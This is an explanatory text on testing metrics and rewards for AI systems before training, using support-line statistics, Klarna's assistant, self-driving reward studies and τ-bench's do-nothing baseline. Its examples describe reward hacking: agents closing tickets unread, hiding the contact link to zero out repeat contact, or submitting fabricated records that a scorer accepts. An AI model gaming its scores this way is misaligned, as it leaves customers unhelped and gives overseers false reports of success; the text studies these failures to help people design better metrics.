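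A rough calculation can include the waits that the published number leaves out. Seven is about 37% of 19, so about 37% of the callers who reached an employee must have held, and the other 63% must have counted as zero. (This ignores people who held for a while before taking a later callback, whose minutes on hold do count.) With the second group's 62 minutes included, the average caller in September waited about 46 minutes to speak to someone, rather than the published 7. The same calculation gives about 95 minutes for October 2024 and 137 for January. So the wait fell by about two thirds between January and September, while the published number fell by about three quarters.

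The agency has a reasonable case for treating the two waits differently. Waiting an hour for a callback is less of a burden than spending an hour on hold, and a single total would hide that difference. But because callback waits count as zero, the average can fall without anyone getting help sooner. If only 20% of September's callers had waited on hold, for the same 19 minutes, the average speed of answer would have been under 4 minutes.

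### The callers outside the averages

About 25 million calls in the year ended without service, and the agency's average wait times exclude all of them. Some callers hung up while holding. Others missed three callback attempts, or heard a message that every line was busy. The system cancelled any callback that staff hadn't made by the end of the day. In September, callers who abandoned the queue had waited 22 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who held until an employee answered.

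Turning people away can even improve the average speed of answer, because it shortens the queue for everyone else. In March 2025 the busy rate reached 29.4%, against about 6% for the whole year, and the average speed of answer fell from 26 minutes to 20. We can't attribute the whole fall to busy messages, because the line also served more callers that month than in any other month of the year, and the auditors didn't try to separate the causes.

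The growth in callers served raises a different question, about quality. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, which comes to about 31 million more over the year. The total number of callers served rose by only about 27 million. On these figures automation accounts for all of the growth, and employees handled slightly fewer calls than before. (The 2024 figures come from an older phone system, and the auditors didn't check them.)

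It is hard to tell whether automation solved those callers' problems. The agency offers a survey after the call, but only to people who spoke to an employee. That excludes callers who dealt only with automation, more than half of all those served. Of the people who answered the relevant question, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The agency also collects feedback about automated services on its website, but it combines this with feedback about every other way of contacting the agency.

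Answering phones faster may also have made service worse in the agency's local offices. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from those offices to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Employees don't serve visitors on the days they answer phones. The auditors didn't examine what happened in the offices, but managers told them they had seen no major problems. The Social Security Administration's press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) reports that visitors' average wait fell by nearly 30% over the year. This is some reassurance, although a yearly average can hide a change that began in July.

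The same press release describes the improvement on the phone line as a fall in "the average wait time from 30 minutes" to 7, but doesn't mention the callbacks. The agency published callback waits on its website during the spring, then removed them in July along with most of its other phone metrics. It had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year, and staff told the auditors that the choice of numbers reflected what each set of leaders thought mattered most to the public. These omissions didn't make the 7-minute figure inaccurate, but they left the public with less information for interpreting it.

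### Klarna's faster chats

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 full-time employees (Hogg, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, 2024). OpenAI's *Klarna* reports that the assistant handled two thirds of the company's support chats in its first month. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and were about as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

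These figures come from Klarna itself. Taken at face value, they show that its customer support became both faster and better. The fall in repeat inquiries is the strongest evidence of improvement because it bears on whether problems stayed fixed. However, OpenAI's account doesn't give the period within which a return counted as a repeat, or compare the assistant with people on similar cases. If the assistant took mostly simple questions, its chats would have been shorter than average no matter who answered them. Equal satisfaction would also be less impressive if the human agents were left with the disputes.

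An outsider's test gives some support to that worry. Gergely Orosz, who writes about technology, found that the assistant repeated the documentation and then passed him "on to human support fast". A quick handover shortens the chat. But chats may also be shorter because software can answer everyone immediately, while a human agent often handles several chats at once and each customer has to wait between replies. That saves the customer time without any loss of care.

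In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer support, and that the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported the remark and a new recruitment drive to ensure that customers could always reach a person. The drive had only two new agents at that point, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first".

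Siemiatkowski named cost and didn't mention speed, though people sometimes tell this as the story of a chatbot that answered too quickly and too badly. Cost and speed often go together when a company pays people by the hour, but an AI assistant can be much cheaper than a person even in a long chat. It's also unclear whether he was talking mainly about the assistant. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna hoped its new recruits would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced human agents, so some of the decline in quality may have been in those agents' work.

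A week after the first headlines, Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna was retreating. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, reported that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, roughly the work of 800 people, and had begun taking harder questions, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service. The new human agents were for more demanding conversations. Klarna still reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

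The company's results that month make the chief executive's remark about quality harder to interpret. He believed that quality had dropped, but customer satisfaction had held steady over two years while support costs per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19, according to CX Dive (2025). The satisfaction score may have hidden a decline in difficult cases by averaging them with many easy ones, or he may have been describing something the survey didn't ask about. The published figures don't show whether either explanation is correct.

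Klarna then expanded its use of AI. CXM (2025) reported from an earnings call that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million. In July 2026 CX Today, a trade publication, described the strategy as a "dual-track model", with AI for routine requests and people for complex or sensitive ones. In November 2026 Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a new personal assistant for shopping, returns and bookings, initially available to a small group of users.

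News stories in late 2026 still cited Klarna as a company that had cut too many jobs. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists it with Ford among companies rehiring after AI systems failed to deliver the expected results. KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* counts it as an "AI boomerang" case, in which a firm rehires for jobs it had given to AI. Klarna did start hiring again, but it was automating more work at the same time. CX Today argues more broadly that rewarding an AI for closing conversations quickly may discourage it from passing customers to a person. The reasoning is sound, but nothing in the public record shows that Klarna trained or judged its assistant that way.

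### Evidence that speed and quality can rise together

Better evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 human customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. The agents could ignore the suggestions. Because they got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare those who already had it with those who were still waiting.

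Agents using the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The beginners' result makes sense if they spend part of a slow chat looking for an answer. A good suggestion saves them the search and may also be better than what they would have found. An expert who already knows the answer saves little search time, and may do slightly worse by accepting a suggestion that is only adequate.

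Issues resolved per hour can mislead because it combines speed with quality. In the invented example, the patient assistant fixes 845 problems in 208 hours, or about 4.1 an hour. The hurried one fixes 770 in 133 hours, or about 5.8 an hour. The hurried assistant's rate is 42% higher, but it leaves more customers with a problem. That may be a sensible trade, but a company couldn't tell from the hourly figure that it had made one. It would also need the share of problems fixed, preferably with easy and hard tickets shown separately. Separating them matters because an average can hide a decline in one group, as the study's average gain hid the experts' small loss of quality.

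## Testing a metric on paper

The numbers in the previous section came from support systems that were already running. Someone choosing a metric for a new assistant has no such records, but can often find a wrong-dimension error on paper in an hour. They can also consider cases that records leave out, by taking a single ticket and writing down how it would end if the assistant handled it carefully, carelessly or not at all.

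### Four steps before any data

1. Write down the goal without naming a metric. For the support assistant it could be "The customer's problem goes away and doesn't come back." A goal like "Tickets close quickly" already has a metric in it.
2. List what would make the work good or bad for the people it affects.
3. Mark each item on the list that would change the score if it changed and everything else stayed the same.
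4. Write out a few complete episodes by hand and rank them by the goal. Then work out the score of each and compare the two orders.

Suppose the list for the support assistant has six items: the fix works, the advice is true, the customer understands it, private details stay private, cases beyond the assistant's ability reach a person, and nobody waits longer than necessary. If the metric is minutes to closing, we can mark only the last item as measured. The goal is a working fix, but a working fix scores no better than a useless one that took equally long, which is enough reason to reject the metric as a measure of this goal.

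The fourth step is still worth doing, because an item can affect the score too little or in the wrong direction. It also tends to convince colleagues who find a checklist abstract. The three invented episodes below all start from the same ticket, about a shop whose card payments keep failing.

| Episode | Rank by the goal | Minutes to close | Rank by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant finds the fault and fixes it, and payments keep working | 1 | 20 | 3 |
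| The assistant sends a link to a help page and closes the ticket, and the customer returns the next day | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The assistant closes the ticket at once, unread | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring by minutes exactly reverses the right order, putting the only episode with a fix last. The metric would still fail if the useless link were judged no better than the unread ticket because it wasted the customer's evening, since the fix should rank above both.

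Other metrics can be tested on the same three episodes. All three get the top score on closure rate. Repeat contact ranks the fix above the link, but the unread ticket ties with the fix if the customer gives up and doesn't come back. Asking the customer a week later whether payments work is the only one of these metrics that passes, because it ranks the fix first and the other two equal.

Each episode has to continue until the outcome is known. If the second story stopped when the ticket closed, it would read like a quick success. It also helps to rank the episodes before anyone calculates a score, since people who know the scores may talk themselves into agreeing with them.

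### Eight checks from self-driving research

This use of hand-written episodes comes from Knox and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on self-driving cars proposes eight checks for a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and one that fails any of the last four may have one. The support examples in the table are invented.

| Check | What to look for | Example in support work |
|---|---|---|
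| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a way of working instead of a result | A bonus for each clarifying question |
| 2. Preference order | Two episodes that people rank one way and the score ranks the other way | Closing a ticket unread beats a 20-minute fix |
| 3. Indifference points | A score that accepts more risk than people would | Guessing pays even when the guess is usually wrong |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in a trained model that the reward pays for | Closing and reopening one ticket to collect closures |
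| 5. Missing attributes | A result that matters but doesn't affect the score | Leaking a customer's address costs nothing |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two items that measure the same result | Separate penalties for a reopened ticket and the repeat contact that reopened it |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A designer who adjusts the reward until the model behaves well in tests | Weights that suit password tickets, later used for payment faults |
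| 8. Incomplete description | Gaps in the written account of the task | Nobody recorded whether an episode ends at closure or a week later |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving, and studied 10 of them closely. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included reward shaping, which means adding points to guide a model towards good behaviour. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another, in a racing game, rewarded staying near the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this was partly why their car didn't take the best line.

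Shaping can make learning much faster, and some methods add hints without changing which policy is best. These methods require the designer to keep the hints separate from the true reward. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping described keeping them separate.

All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error. This can fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of test roads, with unknown effects elsewhere. Knox and colleagues accept changes to the true reward when watching a model has taught the designer something new about what counts as a good result, but they object to changing it merely because the current version is hard to learn.

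### A crash against a parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues wrote two simple episodes. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays safely parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for both episodes under nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely, and the crash had the higher total under seven of those nine.

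A reward can easily score a crash above staying parked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and a crash loses 30. The parked car gets zero, while the car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 30 = 20. Someone reading "100 for arriving, minus 30 for crashing" might not notice the problem, because each number looks reasonable alone.

A designer could repair the order by raising the penalty to 150, so that the halfway crash scores −100. The reward would then pass the preference check, but it might still tolerate far too many crashes. The check on indifference points measures this tolerance by asking how likely success must be before the score favours taking the risk. Write G for the total score of an episode and p for the probability of arriving safely. The score is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

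G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With the invented numbers, this is 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p is one half. Driving would earn a higher expected reward than staying at home even if the car crashed on almost every second trip. If each trip is 10 km, that is one crash every 15 km. For driving to score better only when the car averages more than a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.

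Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. One of the nine rewards was also for the racing game, where real road safety isn't a fair standard. But neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

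The designers could argue that a policy crashes often early in training, so a realistic crash penalty may teach it never to move, and then it learns nothing else. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. The designer should still write down the true value from the start. These were research projects, so the results don't show how the companies that now run self-driving cars score their driving.

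The same calculation works for a support assistant that can either answer a difficult question or pass it to a person. Suppose the proposed metric gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for passing the question on and −0.1 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above 9%. A company that wants the assistant to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right would have to deduct 9 points for a wrong answer. Most people find it easier to say how sure an assistant should be than to choose a penalty, and the formula gives the penalty for any chosen level of confidence.

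### Results that don't affect the score

Leaving something out of a reward has the same effect as declaring that it doesn't matter. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' experience, which may brake and accelerate violently because smoothness earns no reward. They also looked at measures from outside AI research, such as the miles driven per disengagement that California requires companies to report. A disengagement is counted each time a safety driver takes over or the automatic system switches off. The measure covers only two of the eight or so attributes that Knox and colleagues consider important, and caution can worsen it, since a safety driver who takes over early may prevent a crash but still adds a disengagement.

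*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build AI agents. One task is to build an airline reservations agent that follows the airline's policy. The benchmark records an AI judge's rating of how well the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero weight in the final score so that results are comparable with an older benchmark. That is a sensible reason, but training an agent on the score would reward it for following the policy only where a breach would change the bookings or the facts that the customer needed to hear.

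An added attribute needs its own test on paper. Knox and colleagues first considered measuring progress as the proportion of the route completed. They then imagined one taxi service that always stops halfway and another that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The two get the same average score, though most passengers would much rather have the second service. A support team would run into the same trouble if it gave credit for each step of a repair, because an assistant that left every repair half done would match one that finished half of them. (How much each attribute should count, including the price of a minute, is a matter for the design of the reward.)

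### An agent that does nothing

Later work on benchmarks added a test that doesn't require ranking episodes. The designer calculates the score for a policy too simple to be any good, such as doing nothing or giving everyone the same reply. If the policy scores reasonably well, the metric has a problem.

The table applies this trivial-policy test to the invented support example, again assuming that 60% of customers with an unsolved problem come back within a week if they can.

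| Policy | Average minutes | Closure rate | Repeat contact | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give every ticket its full time | 12.5 | 100% | 9.3% | 84.5% |
| Rush the hard tickets | 8 | 100% | 13.8% | 77% |
| Close every ticket unread | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Close every ticket unread and hide the contact link | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both useless policies rank at the top when scored by minutes. The policy that only closes tickets does badly when scored by repeat contact, but the one that also hides the link gets a perfect score. It is therefore worth trying several trivial policies, including at least one that interferes with how the company collects its data.

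In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents. A simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for something, and the agent has a policy to follow and a database it can change. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out in 2024, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

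This happens because τ-bench scores an episode by comparing the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. On some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contain certain text. Some customers ask for things that the agent should refuse, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. In those cases the database should stay unchanged, and often no particular text is required. An agent that quits immediately then gets the same pass as one that looks up the ticket, reads the rules and explains the refusal. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that simply output all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, because a few tasks required only a piece of text that the output was bound to contain.

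Refusing still takes skill, however, and agents sometimes fail these tasks. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks with the same supporting software. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 at its medium setting passed only 30% and o3 20%. If doing nothing passes 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 must have failed at least four that it could have passed by doing nothing. The benchmark could therefore detect harmful actions on these tasks, but it couldn't distinguish a good refusal from no service at all.

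One remedy would be to require some sign of work in the record, such as looking up the ticket and telling the customer why a refund is impossible. Another is to publish the trivial agent's score next to the others, so that readers can use it as a baseline. Zhu and colleagues recommend the second remedy in their checklist for benchmark designers. Only one of the ten benchmarks they assessed had reported such a score.

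The test also works on finished work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source. They gave its scorer three prepared submissions. The correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did invented records with tidy paperwork. An empty file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648. The scorer checked things such as whether the number of records matched the number the agent had reported, but it never compared the records with the true ones.

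Some developers already have most of this test in place. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that builds training tasks and runs a dummy submission through each new scorer to catch software errors. Checking the dummy's score as well would take very little extra effort.

The test should also include scoring an episode known to be good, since a metric can fail good work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer in a later version of τ-bench who asked an agent to cancel two reservations and add up the cost of the others. The agent cancelled them and correctly answered $708. It failed the task because the answer key listed $1,628, which included the two cancelled reservations.

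### What the repairs to τ-bench changed

Several groups have since corrected τ-bench, mostly by fixing wrong or ambiguous tasks. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and missing details in the retail ones, such as an instruction to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had several. Its corrected set is called τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page offers a set that keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and drops those with wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or impossible dates.

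In March 2026 Sierra, the customer-service AI company behind the benchmark, released a new version called τ³-bench. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to expected actions, clearer tasks and stricter criteria, many of them based on outside audits. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the new version also uses an AI judge in 40 of the 114 retail tasks to check written statements about what the agent should have done. The airline tasks are still scored the old way, by comparing databases and checking for required text.

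An agent that does nothing may still pass some airline tasks. The *τ³-bench* documentation for EvalScope, software that runs the benchmark, prints one such task in full. A customer wants to cancel a reservation that the rules don't allow the agent to cancel. The task lists no expected actions or required text, and its statement that the agent should refuse isn't part of the score. An agent that left at once would therefore appear to pass, although this is a deduction from the scoring rule, not a test result.

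A high floor matters less when agents are good. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* runs, which use the version before τ³-bench, the best airline score in November 2026 was 80%. Even if doing nothing passed 38% of those tasks, that agent must have passed at least two thirds of the rest. The floor would matter much more in training, where a model could get more than a third of the available reward by learning only to stay silent.

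### Behaviour that nobody imagined

A paper test covers only the episodes and policies that someone thinks of. In the highway simulation described earlier, a car learned to stop on the ramp so that traffic on the main road could keep moving. Writing that episode down would quickly show that average speed rewards it, but few designers would have thought to include it, because drivers trying to reach a destination don't normally stop on the ramp.

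For this reason, the check for learnable loopholes usually begins with a trained model. To test a suspicious habit, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a real episode that contains it, changing as little as possible to remove it, and scoring both versions. If the version with the habit scores higher, the reward probably encourages it. This comparison can be done on paper, but the habit to test comes from watching a trained model. Zhu and colleagues found a fault in a cybersecurity benchmark in a similar way. In trial runs, agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack, and it turned out that they could reach the target server by a shortcut.

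Testing a metric on paper can also flag problems that never occur. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, read the airline and retail policies in the second version of τ-bench before looking at any agent's behaviour. For each clause, Cao asked whether it covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases and fitted with the other clauses, and whether it relied on anything unstated. Cao found 17 places where a competent agent could defend more than one action, but only 5 of them showed up in failed runs by three models. The two in the retail policy did no harm because the shop's software blocked the disputed actions.

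That is a reasonable result from reading two documents, and some of the other 12 might matter with different customers. But neither a clause-by-clause reading nor a misranked pair of episodes shows how often a problem will arise. Somebody has to rate a sample of real outputs to find that out.

### When people disagree about the ranking

Comparing orders assumes there is a right order to compare with. Knox and colleagues therefore limit the preference check to cases where people agree, such as the crash and the parked car. They list many groups with a stake in how a car drives, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents. As of 2021, they had found no research on how to measure whether a reward served this mix of interests. Interests can also conflict in customer support, where a customer may want a refund the company would rather not give, and both may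 want an answer that creates extra work for staff.

Cao's study shows how a benchmark can hide this kind of disagreement. One clause lets the agent offer a certificate as compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. The three models applied this as a requirement that the customer first change or cancel something, and withheld the certificate. Whoever wrote the answer key had read the clause more generously, so on one task all 12 attempts failed. Across the seven tasks with disputed rules, GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts, compared with 64.5% on the other airline tasks, while the two weaker models' pass rates were only about 5 points lower. Seven tasks are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, but the strongest model had the largest drop, which would be odd if these tasks were simply harder.

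τ³-bench revised all seven tasks but left the policy as it was. Two of them turn on whether a passenger with a basic ticket may upgrade it and then change the flight, which the rules allow only for better tickets. The revised tasks accept this in one case and forbid it in the other. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both, along with any future tasks about the same rule.

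A team can look for such disagreements before it has any data by asking several people to rank the same episodes separately. For the support assistant, these people might include someone from finance, someone who answers the phones and a customer. If they all rank the 20-minute fix first, the team has a firm standard to test the metric against. If they disagree about, say, a quick refund without an investigation, someone has to decide what the goal is, because no metric can settle that and averaging the rankings would only hide the choice.

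### Keeping a record of the choice

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document for recording such decisions. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises, why its designers chose that, what they expect to happen and what evidence would show that they were wrong. The team is supposed to keep updating the report after launch, as people use the system and engineers retrain it, whereas a model card, the more common kind of AI documentation, describes a model at one moment.

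In an entry for the support assistant, the team might write that it chose a follow-up question after a week instead of minutes to closing, and that the finance department objected to the cost. The team might also record an assumption, such as that customers with unsolved problems answer the question as often as everyone else. If complaints later rise while the score stays level, the team will know which assumption to check first.

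Such a record gives the team a written expectation to compare with what the assistant does, which makes a surprise easier to recognise. It preserves a disagreement without settling it, and it can't list behaviour that nobody foresaw. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the idea with several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, but these worked examples aren't evidence that teams with such records choose better metrics.

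## Auditing sampled outputs before training

An output audit estimates how often a metric would give its best score to bad work, which a test on paper can't do. People judge a sample of outputs against the stated goal without seeing the metric's scores, and the team then checks whether those people judged the highest-scoring outputs to be good. The team can do this before any training because the existing model already produces answers of varying quality to the same ticket.

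### How to run an audit

1. Turn the goal into a question that a rater can answer yes or no, such as "Would this make the customer's problem go away and stay away?"
2. Draw past tickets from every level of difficulty and every common type.
3. Have the untrained model handle each ticket several times in a test copy of the support system. Each complete attempt is a draft.
4. Score every draft with the proposed metric, and keep the scores from the raters.
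5. For each ticket, give the raters the draft with the best score and one drawn at random, without telling them which is which.
6. Compare how often the two kinds of draft would fix the problem.

Past tickets are useful because the company often knows what eventually fixed them, so raters can check a draft against a known answer. The sample should also include unsolved tickets, with an engineer's best diagnosis attached, because leaving them out would remove many of the hardest cases. The team should sort tickets by difficulty before it sees any drafts, without using the metric. For example, experienced staff could read each customer's first message and rate how hard the problem looks.

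One draft per ticket isn't enough, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency across attempts with (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It is 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. An assistant that fixes 50% of problems overall might fix the same half every time, or have an even chance with each one. Using a metric to choose between drafts can change the result only in the second case, because in the first case the drafts for each problem either all work or all fail.

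Many tickets take several messages to solve, so another model has to play the customer. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, a 2026 study of complaint handling, suggests that this can work well enough. Raters with at least two years' experience in the service industry gave 200 simulated conversations an average of 4.12 out of 5 for realism.

The random draft shows what the untrained model normally does. The team should draw it from all eight drafts, including the top-scoring one. If the random draft is also the top-scoring one, the raters judge it once and the ticket counts as a tie. Rating all eight drafts would give more information but take four times the work.

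*Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining scientific hypotheses, kept its raters from seeing each other's labels or an AI judge's. If the metric is minutes to closing, the team should also remove the timestamps. This won't hide speed completely, because raters will still be able to guess that a one-line reply was quick.

This kind of audit works only if the team can calculate the metric from a draft. Minutes to closing is easy to calculate, but repeat contact isn't, because a simulated customer has no real payment fault that might reappear.

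### Comparing drafts of the same ticket

If the team pooled the drafts from all its tickets and compared the fastest with the slowest, it would mostly be comparing easy tickets with hard ones. Speed would then look like an excellent metric, as it did in the support log.

When two drafts address the same ticket, the ticket's difficulty can't explain why only one works. If the quicker draft fails more often across many such pairs, choosing drafts for speed lowers quality.

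### A worked example

Suppose the company in the example is considering rewarding its model for closing tickets in fewer minutes. It draws 40 easy tickets and 60 hard ones, twice the usual share of hard tickets, and has the untrained model write eight drafts for each. For each ticket, raters then judge the quickest draft and a random one. All the figures are invented.

| Which drafts would fix the problem? | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | All tickets |
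|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Only the random draft | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| Only the quickest draft | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Neither | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The random drafts would fix 74 problems and the quickest ones 58, a gap of 16 percentage points. On 68 of the tickets the two drafts had the same result, so the whole gap comes from the other 32. With b = 24, c = 8 and N = 100, the standard error of the gap is

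√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(32 − 2.56) / 100 ≈ 0.054

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 5 points to about 27. If the team treated the paired drafts as two separate samples, the interval would be wider, from about 3 to 29.

If choosing the quickest draft made no difference, either draft would be equally likely to win on each of the 32 tickets. An exact paired test shows that a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8, in either direction, would then happen only 0.7% of the time (p = 0.007).

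The team should therefore not train the assistant to minimise minutes to closing. It can keep recording that number for planning, but it needs a different metric for the reward and should audit that metric on fresh tickets. Before seeing any results, the team should decide how large a gap would rule a metric out, so that nobody is tempted to move the limit afterwards.

The gap would be smaller in ordinary work, which has fewer hard tickets than the sample. There is no gap on easy tickets and a gap of about 27 points on hard ones, so with the usual 30% of hard tickets, the overall gap would be about 8 points, with an interval from 1 to 15. This is close to the 7.5 points that the company would lose by rushing every hard ticket. The extra hard tickets made the fault much easier to detect. If the team had drawn tickets in their usual proportions, it could have expected a gap of about 8 points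 with an interval that just reached zero.

The team should next read the 24 tickets that only the random draft would fix. If most of the quick drafts closed the ticket before checking that a payment had gone through, training would probably strengthen that habit. The team should also read the other eight, since quick drafts may sometimes succeed by avoiding a needless step.

If an audit finds no gap in quality between top-scoring and random drafts, the score may be unrelated to quality. A reward needs to favour good work, so before adopting the metric, the team should check that top-scoring drafts are clearly better than random ones.

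A metric that fails may be repairable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy on the flawed reward, compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. The correction mostly lowers the score of behaviour that the reward had wrongly favoured. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the comparisons came from simulated preferences, and the method works best if the original reward is mostly right. Minutes to closing doesn't measure whether problems were fixed, so a correction would have to supply all of that information, and replacing the metric makes more sense.

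### Raters and their disagreements

Raters should understand the work and shouldn't be the people who proposed the metric. Their expertise can matter more than how many of them there are. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared two ways of checking 522 summaries of support cases, using an expert auditor's verdicts as the standard. On almost every measure, an AI judge matched the expert better than the majority verdict of three ordinary annotators did.

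Careful rating is slow. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, report that their raters got through 10 to 15 support conversations in a six-hour day. At that rate, one person would take 13 to 20 days to rate the 200 drafts in the worked example, and having three people rate all of them would triple the total hours of work.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used a plan that needs fewer ratings to check AI judges' criticisms of support and coding agents. Three raters trained together, then independently labelled the same 15 episodes so that the researchers could measure agreement. They then divided the remaining episodes between them, and a senior rater reviewed some of the work. If the company did the same with its first 15 tickets, it would need 260 ratings instead of 600.

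Raw agreement can be misleading because two people will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each approve 80% of drafts. By chance they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so pₑ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as a sign that the labels are well defined, and Pisupati's raters came close with an alpha of 0.78.

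*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) points out that kappa behaves oddly when nearly every draft gets the same verdict. Suppose two raters each reject 3 drafts out of 100, with no overlap. They agree on 94% of the drafts, yet kappa is slightly below zero. This could easily happen with simple tickets, so the team should report raw agreement as well.

Many studies of conversation find agreement below 0.8. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rating conversations for skills such as conflict resolution reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them.

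Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.91 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, but only 0.54 on which of four categories described what became of the disputed claim. If agreement is low in the first batch, the team should try a more concrete question before looking for better raters. For example, "Did the assistant confirm that a test payment went through?" leaves less room for opinion than "Was this good service?"

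Raters will still disagree on some outputs. Singh and colleagues sent conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior rater instead of taking a majority vote. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, used two raters and brought in a third when they differed. *Tiny Moves* used a stricter rule, counting an error only if both raters flagged it independently. This reduces false alarms, but an audit that used it would discard any fault only one rater noticed.

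The team should also check whether its conclusion depends on the disputed cases. In the worked example, if a senior rater decided that 6 of the 24 successful random drafts wouldn't have worked, the gap would shrink to 10 points and the p-value would rise to 0.08. The metric would still look bad, but the evidence against it would no longer be strong.

### Why the best of several drafts previews training

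Training on a metric makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Choosing the highest-scoring of n drafts has the same effect without changing the model. With n = 1, the output is what the model normally produces. As n grows, the chosen drafts score higher and become less typical of the model.

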